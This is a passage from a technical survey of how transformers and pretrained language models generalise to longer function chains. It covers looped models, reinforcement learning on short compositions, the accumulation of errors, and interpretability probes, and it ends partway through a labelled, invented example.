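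Wang, Hu and colleagues also train the output layer to give a "Yes" or "No" after each loop, indicating whether all the moves are complete. At test time, the program takes the answer from the first loop with a "Yes", provided that at least six of the eight loops starting there give a "Yes". The timing has to be precise because the correct answer disappears within a few loops. At 512 moves, the models scored 92.9% with this rule, against 93.2% when the researchers supplied the right number of loops.

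### Loops compared with written steps

Neither looping nor writing out steps always extrapolates further. Looped models trained only on final answers usually reached at most twice their training length. Written steps provide a training target for every hop, so a fair comparison has to give looped models the same information. When Wang, Hu and colleagues did this, the looped models did much better than the written-step models. But those written-step models had no aids for keeping their place, such as index labels. With labelled values, the one-layer transformer of Huang and colleagues extrapolated from five written steps to 160.

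Looping takes less memory than writing out the steps, because a model that writes its steps has to store information about every written token in every layer. Chen measured this for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. The storage for 64 written tokens alone took two to three times as much memory as the looped block needed in total, and the looped block's memory did not grow with the number of loops.

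Savings in time and computation are less certain. Chen compares one looped layer with a 24-layer model, but one layer can also be enough for a model that writes out its steps. In that case, both models need 64 layers in sequence for 64 hops. The looped model also processes the whole prompt in every loop. With 64 functions and one starting value, the layer runs 65 × 64 = 4,160 times, once for each position in each loop. A model that writes out its steps can store its earlier work and process each token once, which takes 128 runs. The looped model can process all positions in parallel, so it need not be slower, but it does more than 30 times as much computation.

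Written results are also easier to check, because each one is a token that experimenters can compare with the correct value. In a looped model, the intermediate results are hidden in the internal state. Kohli and colleagues looked for them by applying the model's output layer to the state after each layer. On two-hop questions, the intermediate entity became readable at the position of the first relation at the same stage of training as the model began to answer new questions. They also cite a study that applied this technique to Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter looped language model, and found little evidence of hidden reasoning steps. Models that learn a separate target for each loop, like those of Wang, Hu and colleagues, avoid this difficulty, because loop 5 directly outputs the result of the fifth step.

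## Reinforcement learning on short compositions in pretrained language models

Most of the models discussed so far started from random weights, so they learned everything they knew about composing functions from the experimenter's data. A pretrained language model has already trained on large amounts of text and code. It can also reason in writing before it answers, so its number of layers need not limit the length of the chain it can compute. Several research groups have tested whether further training on short compositions helps such models with longer ones. The results depend heavily on the training method and on what the model could do beforehand.

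### Imitation and reward

In supervised fine-tuning, a pretrained model continues training on worked solutions and learns to predict each token. In a variant called rejection fine-tuning, the model generates the solutions itself, and the experimenter keeps only those with a correct final answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and a program scores them, usually by the final answer alone. Training then makes high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

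Several of the studies below use a method called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. If attempt i gets the score rᵢ (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), its weight in the update is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time.

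### Training on pairs

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on invented string functions. The model learned the single functions first, so its weights already encoded them when reinforcement learning began. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to chains of two functions. Accuracy rose from near zero to 30% on chains of three and reached 15% on chains of four. Rejection fine-tuning on the same problems did not produce similar gains.

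The model had therefore learned something that carried over to longer chains, although it still failed on most of them. If it applied every function with the same reliability, 30% accuracy on chains of three would mean 67% per function and about 20% on chains of four. The actual 15% is somewhat lower, so the fourth function may have been harder than the first three.

After training on compositions in one task, the model could also compose skills in a different task for which it had learned only the individual skills. This suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened a general tendency, across tasks, to pass one function's result to the next.

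In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) built chains from ordinary maths problems. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of all n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7. The second problem contains the number 1. The researchers call the first answer X, replace the 1 with Y and add that Y is 6 less than X, so the model has to solve the first problem before it can solve the second.

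They trained Qwen3 base models of four sizes with reinforcement learning, either on single problems or on pairs, and tested them on chains of three problems:

| Model size (parameters) | Triples correct after training on single problems | Triples correct after training on pairs | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% | 27.3 |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% | 10.3 |
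| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% | 19.9 |

The 30-billion-parameter model uses only some of its parameters for each token, which may be why it scores below the 14-billion one. The gains on triples are large at every size, but they could come from getting better at linking problems or at solving each one. If errors on the three problems are independent, the smallest model's scores correspond to 74% and 89% accuracy per problem. Training on pairs also improved that model's accuracy on single problems, from 23.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024, a maths competition.

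The construction also allows a shortcut. Y has the same value as the number it replaces, so the answer to a chain is always the answer to its last problem as originally worded. A model that recognised that problem could recall the answer and ignore the rest of the chain. Xu and colleagues checked for this on pairs and found that only 0.43% of attempts had a correct final answer but a wrong first result, so the models rarely used the shortcut.

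### Training at length three, testing up to eight

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, tested much longer compositions. They reused 24 string functions from Yuan and colleagues and added ten rules that determine which earlier results each function receives. In f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), for example, f₇ receives the results of both f₁₁ and f₃. Length here is the number of nesting levels, and some problems branch instead of forming a single chain.

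The models were first fine-tuned on written solutions to compositions of length three. Some were then trained with reinforcement learning on compositions of the same length. The tests used compositions of length one to eight that had appeared in neither stage. After supervised fine-tuning alone, accuracy dropped rapidly as length grew. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 40.3 points on average, and by 43.7 points at length one.

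The large gain at length one shows that the fine-tuned models had a problem with more than length. They had seen every function inside chains of three but often could not apply one on its own. New combinations of a familiar length caused trouble as well. In a related experiment with training compositions of two and three functions, accuracy on triples was:

| Training | Triples seen in training | New triples |
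|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83% | 22% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning | 98% | 55% |

A chain of four is always a new combination for a model trained on three, so part of the improvement on longer chains probably comes from better handling of new combinations, which the models also needed at length three. The score of 22% is far below the near-perfect performance of Ramesh and colleagues' step-by-step transformers on new chains. Those models wrote a fixed list of results, whereas the fine-tuning data here consisted of free-form reasoning selected by its final answer. Such reasoning can contain errors, and it gives the model more problem-specific details to imitate.

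The reinforcement learning had to include compositions. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, Kong and colleagues ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning on either single functions or compositions of three, then tested at length four:

| Training | Accuracy at length four |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on length three | 4.8% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning on single functions | 14.8% |
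| Followed by reinforcement learning on length three | 42.6% |

When eight functions were removed from the reinforcement learning data, accuracy on compositions with those functions fell. Adding examples of each function on its own barely improved accuracy on longer compositions, but adding short compositions that contained the functions recovered much of the lost accuracy. This fits module coverage, since single-function examples never show a function alongside other functions.

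Two other studies also found limits to training on single skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two maths skills separately often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on composed tasks helps with single skills more than training on single skills helps with composed tasks.

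Kong and colleagues also varied the overlap between the supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data. Results on new compositions were best when the two stages had no compositions in common, and worst when supervised fine-tuning had already covered everything in the reinforcement learning data. But supervised fine-tuning did need to include every function. When it left out four, accuracy on new triples after reinforcement learning was 36% instead of 55%, even though reinforcement learning used all the functions.

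### Gains that fade with distance

*Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker transfer to longer problems. Its questions combine historical dates, for example by asking for four events in chronological order. To separate failures to combine facts from failures to know them, the researchers first checked that the model knew each fact under several wordings and could answer each sub-question separately. They then counted how often it still got the combined question wrong.

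They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on questions of different lengths, where length is the number of facts to combine. The table gives the failure rates, with lengths that were missing from training in italics:

| Lengths in training | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 6 | Length 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | *12.0%* | *69.8%* | *78.9%* | *81.1%* |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | *59.5%* | *74.2%* |
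| 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | *76.9%* |
| 2, 4 and 6, with more training | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | *71.9%* |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with more training | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Training on questions of lengths 2 and 4 lowered the failure rate by about 20 percentage points at length 6 but only 7 points at length 8. Including length-8 questions in training lowered the failure rate at that length to 36%, half that of a model given the same amount of training without them. The model could therefore learn to combine eight facts, but training on shorter questions had not taught it to.

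The 7-point improvement is too small to interpret. Only 37 questions at length 8 passed the checks for the untrained model, so 7 points amounts to two or three questions. The drop from 72% to 36% is much harder to attribute to chance.

These questions also differ from function chains because their lookups don't depend on each other. A model can look up the date of the moon landing without knowing when penicillin was discovered. The prompt also limited written reasoning to one to four sentences, which left little room to write out and compare eight dates. When the researchers let a different model, Qwen3-8B, reason at length, its failure rates at lengths 4, 6 and 8 were 29%, 19% and 23%. With short reasoning, they had risen from 57% to 92%. Much of the apparent difficulty with longer questions therefore came from the limit on written reasoning, although only a few questions support the figure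 at length 8. The experiment does not test how far reinforcement learning transfers when the model can write as much as it needs.

The results support a comparison between training methods, which used the same base model and the same questions of lengths 2 and 4. The failure rate at length 4 was 64% after supervised fine-tuning on the answers, 25% after reinforcement learning, and 77% after fine-tuning on written reasoning, which was worse than no further training.

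### Does the model have to see compositions first?

Yuan and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model fine-tuned only on single functions, and it learned to compose them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) report in *Select and Improve* that reinforcement learning helped a model compose longer chains only if the earlier fine-tuning had included compositions, and they note that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

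The task is arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers 0 to 10. An evaluation problem gives a starting value and a list of operations to apply. An inversion problem gives the result and asks for the starting value. In a composition problem, the answer to one evaluation or inversion problem becomes a number in the next.

The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on evaluation and inversion problems, and trained one of them on two-part compositions as well. They then trained both versions with reinforcement learning on compositions of three to five parts. The version trained on two-part compositions improved substantially, but the other did not improve, even though it had learned to solve the individual parts.

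The reinforcement learning problems and the test problems both had three to five parts, so this experiment does not measure extrapolation beyond K. The result concerns what a model needs before it can learn from longer compositions. It does not show whether training on short ones would have been enough.

Another part of the study does test longer chains. The researchers fine-tuned models on problems with two to five operations, then gave them reinforcement learning on either the same lengths or six to nine operations. Some models learned to work forward from the start, some learned to work backward from the result, and some saw both methods. All the figures below are for test problems with six to nine operations:

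| Method taught and test problems | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning on 2–5 operations | Reinforcement learning on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, evaluation problems | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| Backward, inversion problems | 38.9% | 25.6% | 96.0% |
| Both, all problems | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

A model working forward on an evaluation problem writes out a chain of functions. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model trained on at most five operations and solved problems with six to nine at 97% accuracy, so pretrained models do not always need reinforcement learning to extrapolate. However, many compositions in this task are equivalent, because any sequence of additions and multiplications by non-zero numbers reduces to one multiplication followed by one addition. This gives only 10 × 11 = 110 different functions. Longer chains add no new overall functions, although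 a model that writes out each step may never use this fact.

Reinforcement learning on short problems did not help the models that could use only one method. The gain from 47% to 60% in the last row came mainly from choosing the right method for each problem. This appears to contradict Yuan and colleagues' finding that training on compositions of two functions helped with compositions of three.

### Base model, task or starting point

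The amount of partial success can explain much of the conflict. GRPO learns from a problem only if a group contains both correct and wrong attempts. With eight independent attempts, the chance of that is:

| Success rate of a single attempt | Chance that a group contains both correct and wrong attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

A model that has never composed two parts may solve problems of three to five parts too rarely for reinforcement learning to have successes to reward. For example, Krishnamurthy and colleagues used 1,024 problems with eight attempts each. At a success rate of 0.1%, the model would solve, and so learn from, only about eight of those problems in one pass through the data. Models that already solve nearly all problems of two to five operations also have little left to learn from them. Yuan and colleagues trained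 on chains of two, the shortest possible compositions, which a model that can compute both functions is more likely to solve occasionally.

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this account with chains of four string functions. With reinforcement learning alone, the model stayed below 3% accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on compositions instead brought the model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget. Seeing compositions first helped greatly here, but the result does not show that it is necessary. Starting reinforcement learning with pairs of functions might also have given the model its first successes.

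Yuan and colleagues also used a larger base model, a Llama model with more than five times as many parameters as Krishnamurthy and colleagues' Qwen model. Size alone is unlikely to explain the different results. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning gives the model its ability to compose, and that reinforcement learning preserves this ability without extending it to longer compositions.

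In Ma and Anand's task, the model had to write programs from a library of functions, so it had to choose the functions as well as apply them. A wrong choice at any point can ruin a program, which makes occasional success on long problems less likely. In Yuan and colleagues' task, the prompt lists the functions. The two-part problems of Krishnamurthy and colleagues fall between these two tasks. Their prompt gives every operation, but the result of one part can become the amount to add in the next, and the model may have to work backward from there.

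Ma and Anand also found that the kind of composition in the fine-tuning data mattered more than the amount. A handful of examples that could not be simplified was enough, while more than ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. A study that reports "compositions in the earlier data" may therefore describe data that taught the model no composition.

Prior training is the hardest difference to assess. Yuan and colleagues invented their functions, but nested calls such as f(g(x)) are common in program code, and a Llama model has trained on a lot of it. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to apply a familiar procedure to new functions. The transfer between their two tasks is consistent with this. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, by contrast, fine-tuned their model on 2,048 examples in a strict format, going through them 20 times. Without two-part examples, this training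 could have made the model less likely to write anything except a solution to a single problem.

The studies are compatible if a model needs some initial success at composing, which can come from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or starting with short enough problems. A more direct test would use reinforcement learning on two-part problems to train the version of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model that had seen no compositions. If it then improved on three-part problems, that would mean models need to see worked compositions first only when the training problems are too hard. If it still failed, that would support their stronger conclusion.

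### Pretraining data, equivalent chains and difficulty

The training length K is unknown in all of these experiments, because nobody knows how many long procedures a pretrained model has already encountered. An experimenter can control only the longest chain in the later training. Using invented functions ensures that the model has not memorised the answers, but many of them perform familiar operations, such as shifting or rotating letters, under new names. Xu and colleagues built their chains from a public collection of maths problems, so their models may have seen the individual problems before.

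Kong and colleagues define a new composition by its functions and connections, so its overall effect may not be new. For example, rotating a string and shifting its letters along the alphabet give the same result in either order, and two rotations are equivalent to one. A model that writes out its steps can still use the resulting shortcuts, as Pruthi and colleagues found, and scoring only the final answer does not detect them.

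Longer chains can also be harder for reasons other than the number of steps. Some functions lengthen the string, which makes later steps harder because the model has more letters to process. *Compositional Self-Improvement* repeated its experiment with a smaller set of 11 functions that keep the string the same length. Accuracy after reinforcement learning was about 61%, compared with 50% for the full set of 21. The smaller set consists of rotations, shifts and changes of case, which also produce more equivalent chains, and this may contribute to the difference.

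Problems with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty because of their structure. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a task in which the model combines given numbers into an expression with a target value. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems that had more numbers than those in training or required new shapes of expression. The models mastered balanced expressions before those that nest deeply on one side, and continued to struggle when the nesting was on the right. In Yu and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B failed on 39% of one type of four-fact question and 93% of another. The average score at a given length therefore depends on which structures the test includes.

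### Splitting the work across separate calls

A program can also handle part of the task. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies harnesses, the programs that run a language model and control what text each call receives. In their Recursive Language Model, the long input stays outside the prompt. The main model writes code that splits the input into pieces, sends each piece to a new call and combines the answers.

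Researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. They compared the base model with the Recursive Language Model, a harness in which a main model divides the task among separate calls. The base model without a harness often scored higher on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the harness, scores on the long versions closely followed those on the short versions. Training covered only the main model's decisions about how to divide the task, and the separate calls relied on abilities the model already had.

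The part of the harness that mattered depended on the type of task. Running code was enough for following links through a network, because the model could write a short program that worked at any size. The separate calls mattered when every piece of text needed a judgement, such as assigning it to a category.

These tests lengthen the input, and their pieces can often be processed independently, so they do not measure extrapolation to more dependent steps. A listed function chain would be easy to split in the same way. Code could loop through the list, sending the model the current value and the next function and storing each result. Each call would then contain one function and one value, however long the chain was, and the code would track the position in the chain.

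Errors would still accumulate, because each call depends on the previous result. If the model applies a function correctly 99% of the time, it gets through 64 calls without an error about 53% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per call, it does so 94% of the time. Success on long chains would then be evidence of reliable single steps and a correct loop. To find out whether the transformer itself can extrapolate, an experimenter would have to test it without the loop.

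## Finding the cause when accuracy falls with length

Accuracy falls on longer chains even if a model handles the tenth function as well as the first, because each extra function is another chance to make a mistake. An experimenter has to rule out this build-up of errors before concluding that a model cannot extrapolate. The shape of the accuracy curve narrows down the possible causes, and tests on single steps can then distinguish between those that remain.

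### Accumulated slips

Suppose a model applies each function correctly with probability p, regardless of what happened before. It gets two functions right with probability p × p, and k functions right with probability p^k. For p = 0.99, this gives:

| Chain length | 5 | 20 | 50 | 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains without an error | 95% | 82% | 61% | 50% |

If p is the accuracy on a single step, a share s of the chains still succeeds at length ln(s)/ln(p). Half of the chains succeed at about 7 functions if p is 0.9, at 69 if it is 0.99 and at 693 if it is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes.

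Taking the k-th root of the accuracy at each length k shows whether a curve fits this pattern. The fifth root of 95% and the twentieth root of 82% are both about 0.99. If a model with these scores had trained on chains of up to five, its lower score at 20 would not be a failure to extrapolate, because its accuracy per step is the same at both lengths.

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, fitted p^k to the results of five language models on tasks with 5 to 50 steps. They report that the formula explains over 90% of the variation on two of their three tasks. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how much such a summary can hide:

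| Task | Fitted p | 5 steps: measured (fitted) | 10 steps: measured (fitted) | 50 steps: measured (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating seven variables | 0.987 | 98% (94%) | 90% (88%) | 55% (52%) |
| Transforming a 3 × 3 grid | 0.929 | 58% (69%) | 25% (48%) | 10% (3%) |

The formula fits the first task well. On the second, accuracy falls faster than the formula predicts and then levels off. With 40 problems at each length, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between predicted and measured accuracy at 10 steps, so a single error rate does not describe this model's accuracy on the grid.

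### Sharp drops and curves that stay high

Independent errors at each step lower accuracy gradually as chains get longer, so they cannot explain a sudden collapse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved every problem with up to four dependent steps and none with five or more. The paper attributes failures on long chains to compounding errors and illustrates this with a 5% error rate per step. But that rate would leave 54% accuracy at 12 steps, where all seven models tested scored zero.

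Multiplication is a less extreme case. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found that GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers 4% of the time. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that no constant error rate per step fits both results. If the number of steps grows with the product of the digit counts, from 9 to 16, a constant rate would give 39% accuracy at four digits.

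A sharp drop in accuracy on function chains often means that the network has too few layers to apply another function or that the next function is at an untrained position. An untrained position causes a drop just after K, the longest chain length in training, however many layers the network has. If the network has too few layers, the length at which accuracy drops changes with the number of layers, as it did for the neural data router of Csordás and colleagues.

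Accuracy that stays high as chains get longer needs checking too, because a shortcut can produce it. The early models of Kohli and colleagues appeared to follow 80 hops while relying mainly on the end of the prompt. It makes sense to change an early function before running any other test, because a shortcut would make the other results misleading.

| Accuracy as chains get longer | Possible causes | What to measure next |
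|---|---|---|
| Falls by the same factor with every step | Independent slips | Error rate at each step |
| Falls by a growing factor | Error rate rises along the chain, or longer prompts make every step harder | Error rate at each step, for several chain lengths |
| Collapses just after K | Untrained position, or a later layer without the function tables | Accuracy after restarting the chain midway |
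| Collapses at a later length | Too few layers or loops | Accuracy with more layers or loops |
| Stays high | A step the model can repeat, or a shortcut | Response to a changed early function |

### Testing whether errors are independent

The formula p^k assumes that the error rate is the same at every step and does not depend on earlier errors. Accuracy falls with length whether the error rate is constant or rising, and the two curves can be hard to tell apart. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) therefore measures the hazard, which is the error rate at a given step among runs that have had no error before it. If the assumptions behind p^k hold, the hazard is 1 − p at every step and for every chain length.

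Guo, Wu and Yiu (*The Deterministic Horizon*, 2026) report that GPT-4o solved 78% of permutation puzzles that need 10 moves and 34% of those that need 30. If the error rate per step were constant, 78% accuracy at 10 moves would imply 47% at 30. They propose an error rate that starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, which gives 77% at 10 moves and 34% at 30.

However, they estimated these rates from the accuracy curve itself, so the close fit does not show that errors become more frequent within a solution. The model also had to find the moves, which may be harder from the first move in a 30-move puzzle. Comparing the hazard over the first ten moves of short and long puzzles can separate these explanations. If it is the same, the extra errors arise later in the solution. If it is already higher in long puzzles, the longer problem makes moves harder from the start.

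The hazard can also fall along a chain. Suppose half the chains contain only functions the model never gets wrong, and the other half have an error rate of 10% per step. The overall hazard is 5% at the first step but only 1.2% at the twentieth, because most of the difficult chains have already failed. The model is no more accurate at later steps, so experimenters should also report error rates for each function.

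*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that accuracy on long texts falls more slowly than p^k because only a few key tokens determine whether the whole text is correct. This applies less to chains of bijections, where every intermediate result matters.

### What one error does to the rest of the chain

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues used the accumulation of errors to argue that transformers may be inherently limited on long compositional problems. Let ε be the error rate of a single step, and let c be the chance that a wrong value becomes right again at the next step. If s is the probability of having the right value after k − 1 steps, the probability after k steps is

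(1 − ε)s + c(1 − s).

The first term covers chains that stay correct, and the second covers chains that recover. As chains get longer, this probability approaches c/(c + ε). Random bijections on n symbols never map two different values to the same value, so only a second slip can correct the first. If a slip is equally likely to produce each of the n − 1 wrong symbols, c is ε/(n − 1) and accuracy falls toward 1/n, the same as random guessing.

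The argument holds for any system with a fixed error rate above zero, not only transformers. It also does not determine how large ε is. If ε were one in 10,000 steps, about half of all chains of 6,900 functions would still succeed.

Dziri and colleagues supported the argument with experiments on models of that time. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, and it was nearly perfect on the problem sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones. Training on written steps did not remove the failure. They also sorted the errors in the written steps into three types:

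- A local error is a wrong result from correct inputs.
- A propagation error is a correct operation on a wrong input.
- A restoration error is a wrong operation that happens to give the right value.

Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models could perform single steps but failed to plan and combine them. But independent slips would produce the same pattern, because one early slip makes many later values wrong. To measure a step's error rate, an experimenter should compare each result with the function's output for the model's previous value, even if that value is wrong.

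A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty steps. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one error in their steps. In their own tests, Chapra and colleagues found errors in the steps behind 14.5% of correct answers.

### When earlier errors cause new ones

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model has nothing to plan. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, 86% of the runs would still have been free of errors.

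To find out why accuracy fell with length, researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even after an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text alone caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

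Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation will tend to follow a text full of errors with more errors. Versions of Qwen3 that reason in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer to those answers. Removing old turns from the text also reduced the effect in models without such reasoning.

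Sinha and colleagues also gave the models many words in a single turn and measured how many each could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six. These counts do not measure dependent hops because, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, a model can add numbers in any order or in parallel.

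Serval followed up on this work with a 400-step task that scores several abilities separately. For each record, Qwen3-8B had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag codes that had appeared before. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and its error rate on sums and copied codes was roughly steady. Errors in flagging repeated codes rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step in the second half. Some were missed repeats of codes seen much earlier, and others were false alarms. A single accuracy figure would have suggested that the model was getting worse at the whole task.

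When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the effect on the sums and codes was too small to distinguish from zero. A model can therefore process each item correctly even when it gets its position in the sequence wrong.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one of the model's counts. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Each later count was still one more than the count before it, so the model was carrying one error forward rather than making new errors more often. When it was reminded of the correct count before each record, it returned to the correct count within two steps. Serval ran these experiments on one small model with its reasoning mode turned off.

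Earlier errors also matter when language models act through tools. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites repeated runs of the same model on the same task, in which an unusual tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate. The paper treats p^k only as a baseline because recovery can raise the success rate above it.

### Interventions on the chain

The following tests change one part of the problem and measure whether accuracy recovers:

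| Intervention | Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supply all the correct results so far and ask for the next one | Same accuracy at every step | Slips accumulate |
| | Lower accuracy at later steps | The model fails to find or apply later functions |
| Supply wrong earlier results but a correct newest value | Accuracy falls | Self-conditioning |
| Restart midway, with the current value and only the remaining functions | Accuracy recovers | Position, text length or the number of hops per pass caused the failure |
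| Move a function to a position where it appeared in training | Accuracy recovers | Missing module coverage |
| Run more loops | Accuracy recovers | The model can repeat its step but had too few loops |
| Change an early function | The old answer remains | The model ignores part of the chain |

In the step-by-step format, the most useful first test is to supply the model with correct intermediate results. It is also informative to make the earlier results wrong but keep the newest one correct. The next lookup depends only on the newest value, so if accuracy still drops, the earlier errors must have influenced the model in some other way.

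A restart shortens the prompt, moves the functions to earlier positions and reduces the number of hops at the same time. To test position alone, an experimenter can keep the chain at a trained length and rearrange its functions. Ramesh and colleagues call the number of functions outside their usual slots the displacement. If accuracy falls as displacement grows, the model has a coverage problem that does not depend on chain length. Rearranging the functions usually changes the correct answer, so the experimenter must recalculate it.

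Adding layers requires retraining, whereas a looped model can run extra loops with the weights it already has. If a deeper network succeeds after retraining, that shows the architecture can handle the chain, but the original weights may have failed for reasons other than too few layers. If extra loops do not help, too little depth may still have been a problem, because the model may be unable to repeat its step reliably.

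Interventions on written results rely on the model using what it writes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sorts models' responses to altered reasoning steps by whether the error carried through to the answer, the model corrected it, or the model bypassed the altered step. The error carried through 33.5% of the time after early changes and 22.5% of the time after late ones. These figures combine tasks of different difficulty, and difficulty had a larger effect than the position of the change. If a model still gives the right answer to a function chain after an intermediate result is made wrong, it may be working out the chain again from the prompt.

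### Reading the intermediate values

In the direct format, experimenters have to look for intermediate values inside the network. Kohli and colleagues did this with the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. It applies the model's output layer to the internal state after an earlier layer, giving every token a score as if the network had stopped there. For the chain f, g, f, g starting from a, the highest-scoring token might be c after one layer, then b, a and d after later ones. If b appears but a never does, the problem may be in the third hop.

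A network may compute a value that the logit lens misses, because early layers may encode it in a form that the output layer cannot read. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) therefore used Patchscopes, which inserts an internal state into a second prompt designed to make the model describe an entity, so the remaining layers can translate the state into words. Patchscopes could identify entities in early layers that did not yet appear among the output layer's top tokens.

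The order in which values become readable can also mislead. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions about real facts with up to four hops. On four-hop questions, the final answer became readable in Llama 3 8B at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate entity at layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts early and selects among them later, instead of following the hops in order. Random bijections have no such associations to recall, so the order is easier to interpret there.

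### Replacing internal states

An intermediate result that can be read from the model's activations may have no effect on its answer. Activation patching can test whether it does. For example, the chain f, g, f, g gives c, b, a, d when it starts from a, and a, d, b, c when it starts from b. An experimenter can replace the state that holds the second result in the first run, b, with the state that holds the second result in the second run, d. If the model uses that result, the remaining f and g should turn d into b and then c, so the answer should change from d to c.

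A change to exactly this answer is much better evidence than a change to an arbitrary wrong answer, which any disruptive patch can cause. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not use that state, or it may also store the value elsewhere.

Biran and colleagues used a variant called back-patching to study questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They discarded questions that the model could answer without the song or without the first relation, and selected those where it could answer for each fact separately but failed to combine them. For each of these failures, they ran the prompt once, copied a state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, and continued the run. The state then passes through the layers in between a second time, much like an extra loop.

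Back-patching with the best choice of layers corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. Biran and colleagues conclude that the second hop often starts too late, in layers that no longer contain the fact it needs. Their conclusion matches the explanation that ordinary transformers need separate copies of their facts in different layers.

The percentages are an upper estimate of how often this is the cause, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some successes may be accidental. A useful control would count how often the procedure produces a particular wrong entity of the same type as the correct answer.

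The timing of the first hop gives mixed support. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity first became readable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. In two of the six models, it became readable slightly earlier when the model failed. Another possibility, based on Liu and colleagues' recall account, is that back-patching helps by giving the model a second chance to recall the fact.

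### A constructed example

The three models in this example are invented. Each is a looped transformer trained on chains of up to five random bijections on 200 symbols, and each answers 66% of chains of eight correctly. All three respond correctly to changes in early functions, so they all use the start of the chain.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Every result | Every result | Final result only |
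| Length 5 | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Length 8 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Length 12 | 54% | 38% | 1% |
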